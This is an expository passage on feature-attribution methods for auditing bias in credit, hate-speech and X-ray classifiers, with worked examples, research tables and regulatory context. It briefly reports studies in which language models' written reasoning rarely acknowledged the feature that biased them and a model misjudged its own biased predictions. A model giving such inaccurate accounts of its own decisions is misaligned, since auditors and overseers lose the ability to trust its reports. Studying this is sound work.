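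When nothing is known about the applicant, the expected prediction is the overall approval rate, 0.45. Once his long credit history is known, the prediction is 1, whatever his gender. Two methods give different predictions when only his gender is known. One fills in the missing credit history independently, by drawing it from all applicants, which gives 0.45. The other fills it in conditionally, by drawing it only from men, which gives 0.60.

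| | Filled independently | Filled conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| v(man) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| v(long history) | 1 | 1 |
| v(man, long history) | 1 | 1 |
| Score for gender | ½(0.45 − 0.45) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.60 − 0.45) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.075 |
| Score for history | ½(1 − 0.45) + ½(1 − 0.45) = 0.55 | ½(1 − 0.45) + ½(1 − 0.60) = 0.475 |

The scores in both columns add up to 0.55, the difference between his approval and the average. But the lender could use the left-hand column to report that gender played no part, while a critic could use the right-hand column to report that being a man helped. The conditional score for gender would be −0.075 for every woman, whether she was approved or refused.

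Both calculations are correct, but independent filling, usually called interventional, measures what the model responds to, while conditional filling, also called observational, measures what an input reveals about the likely decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so it scored zero under independent filling. It received a nonzero score under conditional filling because it is correlated with the inputs the model used.

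This is why some researchers favour conditional filling for finding proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects it with redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, where an address stands in for race. But the conditional score of 0.075 reflects only that men more often have long histories. It does not show that the lender uses gender, because the decision would stay the same if the auditor changed "man" to "woman" and left the long history in place. A table of credit history by gender would show that difference more directly, and Chen and colleagues concede that correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

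Each method also has practical drawbacks. Independent filling can test the model on impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Conditional filling requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which Cickovic and Serafino describe as computationally demanding and fragile when there are many inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but then proposed assuming independence to simplify the calculation. In this example, gender gets 0.075 under their definition but zero under the simplified calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of filling method as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, so an auditor should report it along with the other settings.

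An ordinary SHAP report on the Apple Card model's inputs would have had no row for gender. A conditional score for gender would have required each applicant's gender, which an auditor also needs to measure the disparity directly.

Correlated inputs can make explanations less reliable even when nobody is looking for a proxy. Cickovic and Serafino generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, and checked whether SHAP, LIME and two other methods ranked the inputs in the true order of importance. With independent inputs, the rankings were almost perfect. With mildly correlated inputs (a median correlation of about 0.20), the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the "true order" came from the formula that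 generated the data, not from the trained models, so some of the errors may be the models' own, accurately reflected in the explanations.

### When a score is no better than a guess

People often read a score of zero as "this input makes no difference" and a positive score as "more of this would help". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither reading is reliable for SHAP or for integrated gradients, a related method designed for neural networks.

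Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a comparison set. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose an auditor uses such a score to decide whether a model responds to an input near a particular applicant. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, both taken over the worst case. Then

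specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so it does as well as the theorem allows. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score. This is possible because a complete method's score also depends on the model's predictions for people quite unlike the applicant, and changing those predictions can produce any score.

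For example, if a model's only input is income, the score for income is the model's prediction for the applicant minus its average prediction. If the two predictions are equal, the score is zero, even if the chance of approval rises steeply with income at that point.

The theorem requires an input that varies continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It also requires a comparison set that includes cases outside the neighbourhood being studied, and a model from a family, such as neural networks, that can behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. The theorem therefore applies to income or length of credit history but not, as stated, to a gender field with two values, for which a counterfactual test is enough.

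Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often attribution fails in practice, since a worst-case result does not show this. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at a single point sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

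They recommend querying the model directly, which is a form of counterfactual test. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in output when one input moves by up to 5%. By their formula, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing such a change, so five queries have at least a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance. For ten inputs varied together, they put the number of queries needed at roughly 20,000.

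### Mediators and missing applicants

Even a perfect account of the model's inputs can miss unfairness that arises outside the model. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) discusses this problem for partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. If gender is not an input, no plot will include it, even if other inputs act as proxies for it. A plot can also hide discrimination that passes through a mediator, a variable that gender affects and that affects the decision. Credit history would be a mediator if women had shorter histories because lenders had put mortgages in their husbands' names.

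Controlling for a mediator can hide a disparity. In the worked example, every applicant with a long credit history is approved and every other applicant is refused, so a regression that holds history equal shows no difference between men and women, even though their approval rates are 0.60 and 0.30. The New York regulator's finding about women and men with equivalent credit characteristics is compatible with such a disparity, but nothing it published shows that one existed. Whether to hold credit history equal depends on whether it is a legitimate reason to treat people differently, which is not a purely statistical question.

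Hansen and Loftus also simulated a hiring process for 2,000 job seekers, in which 63% of one gender applied but only 23% of the other. Age and gender affected experience, and experience affected the chance of an interview. A model trained only on the applicants produced a different plot from one trained on all the job seekers. An auditor with only the applicants' data can therefore get a misleading picture of the wider population. The New York data likewise covered only people who had applied for the card.

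Hansen and Loftus left SHAP and LIME to future work, but in the worked example, SHAP scores also depend on the audit sample. If 80% of the sample were men and the lender changed nothing, the average approval rate would be 0.54 instead of 0.45. The same approved man's conditional score for gender would fall from 0.075 to 0.03, and his independent score for history would fall from 0.55 to 0.46.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

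An explanation method can also work less well for one group than another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's. They explained neural networks and simpler logistic regressions, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and recidivism.

LIME's accuracy sometimes differed greatly between groups. For a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, it was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. For a neural network that predicted income, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. For logistic regressions, the corresponding gaps were only 2.0 and 2.4 points, probably because one weighted sum can approximate another fairly well. In the intensive-care and recidivism data, the gaps were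 small even for neural networks.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an auditor who measures a model's demographic parity difference from its explanation will be off by exactly the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. Suppose LIME overestimates women's approval rate by 0.05 and gets men's right. If men's true rate is 0.30 higher than women's, the difference will look like 0.25.

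SHAP had no such gap when it used all the model's inputs, because its scores always add up to the prediction. This is limited reassurance, since both columns of the worked example add up correctly but disagree about gender. SHAP also developed gaps when the researchers used only some of the inputs to keep explanations short.

One method for closing the gaps was to train LIME's imitation model twice, giving more weight the second time to the cases it had got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the recidivism data. Training small decision trees, used as explanations, on equal numbers from each group brought little consistent improvement.

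Later research looked for causes of these gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that LIME's gaps grew when the training data covered one group's range poorly, when inputs related to outcomes differently in each group, and when the model lacked an important input. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reported that gender gaps in explanation quality persisted in language models trained on especially unbiased data, which suggests the explanation methods are a cause. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether the explanations that language models write for their own decisions change less with the decision for some groups than for others.

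A clearer explanation can mislead people if they take clarity as a sign of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard describe research in which students judged simplified decision-tree explanations fairer than complex ones, even though the underlying decisions were equally biased.

### Tracing a measured disparity to an input

The strongest case for using attribution in a bias audit starts with a disparity that someone has already measured. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) used the Shapley formula to divide the demographic parity difference among the inputs, rather than to explain one person's prediction. For two groups, this amounts to averaging each input's ordinary SHAP score within each group and subtracting one average from the other.

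In the worked example with independent filling, credit history's average score is 0.15 for men and −0.15 for women, while gender's score is zero for everyone. Credit history therefore accounts for the whole disparity of 0.30. If another lender ignored credit history and approved 60% of men and 30% of women by lottery, its approval rates would match the first lender's, but gender would account for the whole disparity. The attribution therefore distinguishes two lenders that have the same disparate impact ratio, 0.5.

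Begley and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide a disparity from their method. They trained a model to predict high incomes from census data, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The two models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the disparity between the sexes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, but an ordinary importance score for sex would have made the new model look much fairer. Their method gave sex a score of zero in the new model and gave marital status and relationship higher scores than before, because the model had switched to proxies. The developer could move the disparity from one input to another but could reduce the total only by making outcomes more equal.

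This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, which concerns what happens when an input changes. The breakdown divides up an existing disparity, and completeness, one of the properties behind the theorem's negative result, ensures that the parts add up to the total. The breakdown does not show that removing credit history would remove the disparity, because a retrained model might find another proxy, as the census model did.

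The auditor still has to say how missing inputs were filled, because conditional filling would split the 0.30 equally between gender and history. The auditor also needs to know each person's group or estimate it, as the July 2026 lending study did from surnames and postcodes. Once the breakdown shows that an input contributes to the disparity, the auditor can question it much as they would a rule in a readable list. In the census data, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and also contributed heavily to the disparity. Begley and colleagues suggest weighing these two contributions when deciding whether using the input is legitimate.

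### What refused applicants must hear

US law gives applicants a narrow right to an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), on lenders that use complex algorithms, repeats that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Choosing the nearest item on a sample form is not enough. The bureau has since archived a later circular on those forms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

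Many of the Apple Card complaints fell outside the duty to give reasons. According to the New York regulator, the law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not the amount or terms of credit they grant, so a woman who received a low limit had no right to know why.

For a refusal notice, independent filling is better because conditional filling can give a score to a factor that the lender never used. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods for a related purpose, using loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP score and set them to average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. But their model was a logistic regression, for which independent SHAP scores follow directly from the weights, so the result may not hold for a deep network.

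The same choice makes it hard to detect proxies from a notice. In the worked example, every refused applicant would receive the same accurate reason, a short credit history. That notice would go to 70% of the women and 40% of the men, but nobody could tell this from a single notice. An auditor would have to collect many notices and know who received them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer uses the test that would reveal such a pattern. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will stop using disparate impact, the standard under which unequal outcomes alone can violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the main changes, so federal rules still require lenders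 to explain individual refusals. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

Lenders that use language models may be unable to meet even the narrower duty. *Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares current explanation methods with six regulatory frameworks and concludes that they cannot meet the requirements for financial systems built on large language models. The computation needed for an exact SHAP calculation doubles with each extra token, so even a 30-token text has over a billion sets of tokens to consider. LIME can rank the same inputs differently each time it runs. A model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute, since only 1 of 426 biased outputs in controlled experiments acknowledged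 the feature that had biased it.

The argument about computation is the weakest of these, because practitioners rarely calculate SHAP exactly, and the computation required matters much less for a credit model with 20 inputs. The problems with LIME and written reasoning are more serious, because a lender could send an applicant a plausible reason that had little to do with the refusal. Guo and colleagues call for either fundamental advances in interpreting language models or limiting their use in finance to what current methods can explain.

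## Finding bias in hate speech classifiers

Online platforms use hate speech classifiers, most of which are now deep networks, to help decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Unlike an applicant's gender, which a lender's model may never receive, the identity in question often appears in the text as a word such as "Muslim" or "gay". Feature attribution can then give that word its own score.

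Bias in hate speech classifiers is easy to demonstrate. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Words like "gay" appear relatively often in comments that people have labelled toxic, so the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found the same fault in a classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. It flagged as hate speech both a racist post containing the word "black" and a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa.

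Garg and colleagues made this comparison into a counterfactual test that swaps one identity word for another. A classifier passes if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every swapped version x′. Here f is the toxicity score and ε is the largest change the auditor will tolerate.

For some time, it was unclear whether attribution could find the same bias. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), a review of work on language processing, left open how to spot unfairness automatically in the explanation of a single prediction, and how to draw a conclusion about the whole model from such explanations. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang et al., 2026) tested both. The results were fairly encouraging for spotting unfairness in single predictions, but discouraging for drawing conclusions about the whole model.

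They used two collections of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They selected comments that mention race, gender or religion and removed those that insult a group. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on thousands of these comments. They also asked three small chat models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no to whether a comment was toxic.

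### One comment, two measures

Wang and colleagues tested whether predictions that rely more on identity words are also more unfair. For each prediction, they measured reliance as the largest attribution that any identity word in the comment receives, and individual unfairness as the change in the model's score when the identity word is swapped for another group's.

Take a harmless comment and a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

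| Version of the comment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbour runs the bakery | 30 |
| My Christian neighbour runs the bakery | 8 |
| My ___ neighbour runs the bakery (word masked) | 12 |

Individual unfairness is |30 − 8| = 22. An auditor needs an attribution method to measure reliance. The simplest is occlusion, which masks a word and records the change in the score. Masking "Muslim" changes the score by 30 − 12 = 18. The comment contains no other identity word, so the comment's reliance is also 18.

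The two measures can disagree. If the classifier also gave the Christian version a score of 30, unfairness would be zero but reliance would still be 18, because the model would be reacting to any mention of religion. If the masked version scored 30 and the Christian version 8, reliance for the Muslim version would be zero and unfairness 22. However, the auditor would catch this second case by also masking "Christian" in the swapped comment. When the two versions differ in one word and m is the masked comment,

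|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(m)| + |f(x′) − f(m)|

so unfairness cannot exceed the reliance of the two versions added together. Occlusion is thus already close to a swap test, with a blank in place of the second identity.

Wang and colleagues tried 16 variants of attribution, including occlusion, gradient methods, attention methods and KernelSHAP. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word inside the network. Each word has many such numbers, so the method has to combine the results. It can take their mean, in which positive and negative values can cancel out, or their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures size and ignores sign. Attention methods use the weights with which a network combines information from different words. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values familiar from credit models.

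### Which predictions to suspect

The table shows the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for comments about race in Civil Comments.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

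Occlusion and the L2 versions of gradient methods did well across most models and kinds of bias. The mean versions did badly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fact that these versions must get the direction of each word's effect right as well as its size. An auditor who chose KernelSHAP for Qwen3-4B because SHAP is well known would have learned almost nothing about which predictions were unfair.

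The correlations are modest, especially for the chat model, but ranking predictions by reliance can still be useful. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race and flagged the half with the highest reliance, measured by the L2 norm of the gradient. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other, so the flagged half contained about 98% of all the unfairness. However, this rule always flags half of the predictions, no matter how fair the model is. An auditor can use it to decide which comments to check first, but still has to swap words in those comments to measure the bias.

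They also tried a cheaper-looking alternative, asking a language model about the bias. In one version, the judge had to say whether stereotypes had influenced a prediction. In the other, it had to list the words that had most influenced the prediction, and Wang and colleagues flagged the prediction if an identity word was among them. Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B judged the same ones. The last column follows from their published averages:

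| Way of flagging | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, rest | Share of all unfairness in the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | under 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |

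The predictions of its own that Qwen3-4B flagged as possibly biased were fairer than the ones it didn't flag. GPT-OSS-120B did better as a judge, but still missed most of the unfairness. Both models date from 2025, so stronger ones might do better. Still, the comparison is some evidence against relying on a model's explanations of its own decisions when an auditor can calculate attributions instead.

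More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a method's faithfulness and its success at finding bias. They measured faithfulness with two standard tests, which mask either the words that an explanation ranks highest or all the others, and check how the prediction changes. On BERT, a method called DecompX was the most faithful but reached a correlation of only 0.40, while attention scored much lower on faithfulness and reached 0.62.

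This seems to conflict with the premise that an explanation must be faithful to be useful in an audit, but the problem may lie in the faithfulness tests. They score the ranking of every word in the comment, while a bias audit needs only the identity words. They also penalise methods that ignore sign. Occlusion without signs ranks words by how much they change the classifier's score, whether they raise or lower it, so masking its top words has mixed effects. It therefore scores poorly for faithfulness on BERT, although it found bias there better than any other method. A high faithfulness score is not a reason to choose a method for finding bias.

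### Which model to choose

A regulator or a buyer often wants to know which of several models is fairest. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions they had tried to make less biased. They tested seven versions of BERT in all. On a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, they measured each version's average reliance, then checked whether it predicted that version's individual unfairness on separate test comments.

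Attribution methods only sometimes identified the fairer versions of a model. None was consistently as good as measuring individual unfairness on the validation set, which ranked the versions of the chat models perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce bias also change how attributions behave, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two versions. A rule such as "reliance on identity words must stay below 0.2" would therefore be a poor legal standard. This problem does not arise within one model, where reliance is a decent way to sort predictions.

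Neither reliance nor unfairness on the validation set predicted which models would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates. Individual unfairness and gaps between groups are separate problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. For BERT and race, training on comments with swapped identity words cut average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50. But the disparity in false negative rates (the rates at which the model misses toxic comments) rose from 10.0 to 18.5, and the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9.

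Garg and colleagues had explained how this can happen. If comments about two groups differ in other ways, a classifier can treat both comments in every swapped pair the same and still make more mistakes on the comments people actually write about one group. Here too, outcome disparities have to be measured separately, using error rates on labelled comments.

### Attribution as a training signal

If a model leans too heavily on identity words, a developer can penalise it for doing so. Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT to minimise

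L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, φ(w) is the attribution of identity word w, and the sum runs over the identity words in the comment. A larger α pushes those attributions harder towards zero. Their attribution method resembles occlusion, but it also varies the words around the masked one, so φ measures the word's effect apart from its context. The model could still learn that a word is hateful in particular combinations.

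They tested the result on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing identity words. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted any flag as a false positive.

| Classifier | Correct on news articles | F1 score on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.8% | 67.9 |
| BERT with identity words deleted | 89.8% | 63.4 |
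| BERT with a mild penalty (α = 0.1) | 83.2% | 69.5 |
| BERT with a strong penalty (α = 1) | 90.1% | 66.7 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The strong penalty cut false positives on news articles by more than half and barely reduced performance on Gab. Deleting the words worked about as well on the news articles, but it made the model worse at recognising hate speech than the penalty did. The results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences in F1 may be noise.

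Wang and colleagues tried the same idea with many attribution methods and chose the strength of the penalty by weighing accuracy against fairness. The penalty consistently reduced disparities in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. It also reduced individual unfairness for race and the disparity in accuracy for gender. When they penalised integrated gradients in BERT, the best setting for false negatives reduced the racial disparity from 8.9 to 2.1 and lowered accuracy by one point. But the disparities in accuracy and false positives were larger than in the ordinary model, even with the settings chosen to reduce them.

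Training a model to give identity words low attributions could also hide its bias instead of removing it, as in fairwashing. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained this way. Occlusion and most L2 methods still found the biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much less informative, particularly when the training had targeted attention. Integrated gradients also did worse after training that targeted gradients.

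So an auditor should find out which attribution methods, if any, the developer used in training, and then use a different one. Occlusion seems the safest of those tested, perhaps because it depends on the model's output for an altered comment. But these developers were trying to make their models fairer, and the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer tried to deceive the auditor.

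### When a swap test is enough

An attribution succeeds on this benchmark if it agrees with a swap test, so it can at best approximate a number that the auditor could have measured. Gradients and attention also require more access to the model than a swap does. An auditor who knows the relevant words should normally just swap them when a comment mentions one of two groups, as with a suspected zip code.

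Attribution could save time if there are many groups. Wang and colleagues report that a gradient for Qwen3-4B took about 0.24 seconds per comment. An explanation method that ran the model only once took 0.068 seconds, so a swap should take about as long. At these speeds, an auditor who calculated a gradient for every comment and then ran swaps on only the suspicious half would save time if each comment needed more than about seven swaps. Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 identity terms, so some audits would need more than seven. Occlusion would save little, because masking every word in turn took 4.2 seconds per comment.

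A better reason to use attribution would be that some swaps of identity terms make no sense. Garg and colleagues note that people use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight", so a good classifier should score the two differently. They call such pairs asymmetric and warn that demanding equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. Other sentences need more than one change. For example, "Christians go to church" becomes odd if only "Christians" is changed to "Jews".

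An auditor can still calculate an attribution for these comments, but it is hard to interpret. A high score for "gay" in "That's so gay" may only mean that the classifier has correctly detected the insult. The benchmark doesn't resolve this, because Wang and colleagues removed comments that insult a group and used a swap to measure success. Attribution may work well on comments that nobody can sensibly swap, but they did not test this.

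Attributions can help when nobody knows which word to swap. Kennedy and colleagues averaged attributions over their test posts and listed the 20 words that pushed BERT most strongly towards "hate". Most were slurs or names of groups, but the list also included "nitrous", "Niro" and "Nihon", a Japanese name for Japan. BERT breaks rarer words into fragments, and these three words probably begin with the same fragment as a common racial slur. The paper does not discuss them. An auditor with a list of identity words would be unlikely to test "nitrous", but the attributions are enough to raise suspicion, and a few substitutions could confirm it.

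This is a real but small example of attribution revealing something unexpected. The main benchmark did not test whether attribution can find biases nobody had thought of, because its reliance measure counts only words that researchers had already listed. The list need not be complete, since detection hardly suffered when Wang and colleagues cut the gender list from 222 words per gender to a handful of pronouns. But an auditor must still think of gender to write even the short list. Such a list would not help with a classifier that penalises a dialect, because the text may contain no identity words.

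*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes a training method that needs no list of identity terms in advance and, as a by-product, extracts the words that most influence the model. It reports substantial improvements on several measures of bias. Wang and colleagues had less success with an attention-entropy method, one of the remedies they tested. It reduced average individual unfairness in only about 17% of their comparisons on Civil Comments and 50% on Jigsaw, so an auditor should probably treat the extracted words as leads to investigate.

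Wang and colleagues also did not test models that reason before answering. These models write text between reading the comment and giving a verdict, and bias can enter there. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) ran swap tests on reasoning models with data on income, credit and recidivism. Reasoning removed some differences between swapped pairs but created others, and the new differences could be five times as large per pair as the reductions. Attributions for the input words might miss bias that enters during reasoning, while a swap test covers the whole process from input to answer.

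### What people see in an explanation

A program read the attributions in these tests, but in many audits a person would. Wang and colleagues ran a small study with six annotators and 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. The annotators saw explanations from different methods and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias, and the researchers compared these ratings with individual unfairness.

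| Explanation shown | Correlation with individual unfairness | How easy to interpret (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The explanations that people found easiest to interpret were among the least useful to them. The method that produced them had done well when a program read the scores, so an automatic benchmark is not enough to decide which explanation to show a human auditor. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without signs helped them more.

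With only 48 comments, though, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.17 to 0.64. The order of the methods could easily change in a larger study. Wang and colleagues also report no ratings from people who saw the comment and prediction without an explanation, and some annotators might have guessed which predictions were biased even without one.

Other researchers train classifiers to give explanations that match the words human annotators marked as evidence. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports explanations 2.4 times as good as those of existing methods. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied whether explanations match the annotators' words equally well for posts about eight groups. They found that making a model's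 predictions less biased did not by itself close the gaps between groups, but a combination of training methods narrowed them considerably.

Explanations that closely match human judgement can be the wrong goal for a bias audit. If a classifier flags a harmless comment because it contains "Muslim", a faithful explanation should point to that word, and a human annotator should disagree with it, revealing the bias. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found that fairness and human-like explanations were unrelated in two other text-classification tasks.

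People can also be misled by explanations that contain no errors. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people the predictions of a deliberately unfair model. The model, a simple rule rather than a deep network, predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, all correct but irrelevant to how the model decided.

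People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and trusted it more than the group that saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the rule. The researchers had deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed it, so the experiment isn't evidence against attribution. It does show that a developer can make a biased model look fair by choosing what to display, without saying anything false.

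Showing people a measurement of bias may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions where the display included the model's overall bias under a chosen definition of fairness. It found that these explanations made people's decisions with the AI fairer. The researchers had no access to the model behind COMPAS, so they generated the explanations with random numbers. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a bias score, not whether anyone can calculate a correct one.

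## Unsuspected bias in X-ray classifiers

Auditors of a hate speech classifier can start with a list of identity words, but they have no such list for an X-ray classifier. The classifier may respond to a scanner setting, a hospital's label or some trace of the patient's background that no radiologist has noticed, so nobody can specify in advance what to change in a counterfactual test. X-ray classifiers are therefore a good test of whether explanations can reveal biases that nobody thought to look for.

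Researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Suppose one hospital contributes mostly very sick patients to a shared dataset and stamps its initials on every image. A network trained on the dataset may learn to treat the initials as a sign of illness. If that hospital mainly serves one ethnic group, the initials also become a proxy for ethnicity, and healthy people in that group will get more false alarms.

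### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut that the auditor does not know about. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of bone development from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to name dog breeds in photographs. For some networks, they first added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as hands of children before puberty. Because they had planted the shortcut, they knew what a correct explanation should show.

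They checked that a network had really learned the shortcut by calculating its "spurious score". If the planted signal goes with class j, the score is

P(network predicts j after the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. This score is a counterfactual test that determines whether the network uses the tag, but only someone who already knows to add a tag can run it.

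They then looked at what explanations would have shown. For an image, feature attribution gives each pixel a score, which software displays as a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with an index of visual similarity, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it in three measures:

- Known signal: how closely the reliant network's map for a tagged image matches a map that highlights only the tag. This should be high.
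- Unknown signal: how closely the reliant network's map for an untagged image matches the normal network's map for an untagged image. If this is high, an auditor who has only untagged images sees nothing odd.
- False alarm: how closely the two networks' maps for a tagged image match. If this is high, a normal network looks as if it relied on the tag too.

They tested four attribution methods. These are the results for hand X-rays with the simplest method, the gradient, and with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network:

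| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag the network used, but it produced similar maps for networks that did not use the tag. An auditor who trusted it would therefore often conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. Earlier research had found that such methods hardly depend on a network's upper layers, which suggests that they mostly trace whatever stands out in the picture. None of the four methods detected reliance on blur, even when the auditor had the right images.

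### Why an untagged image gives no warning

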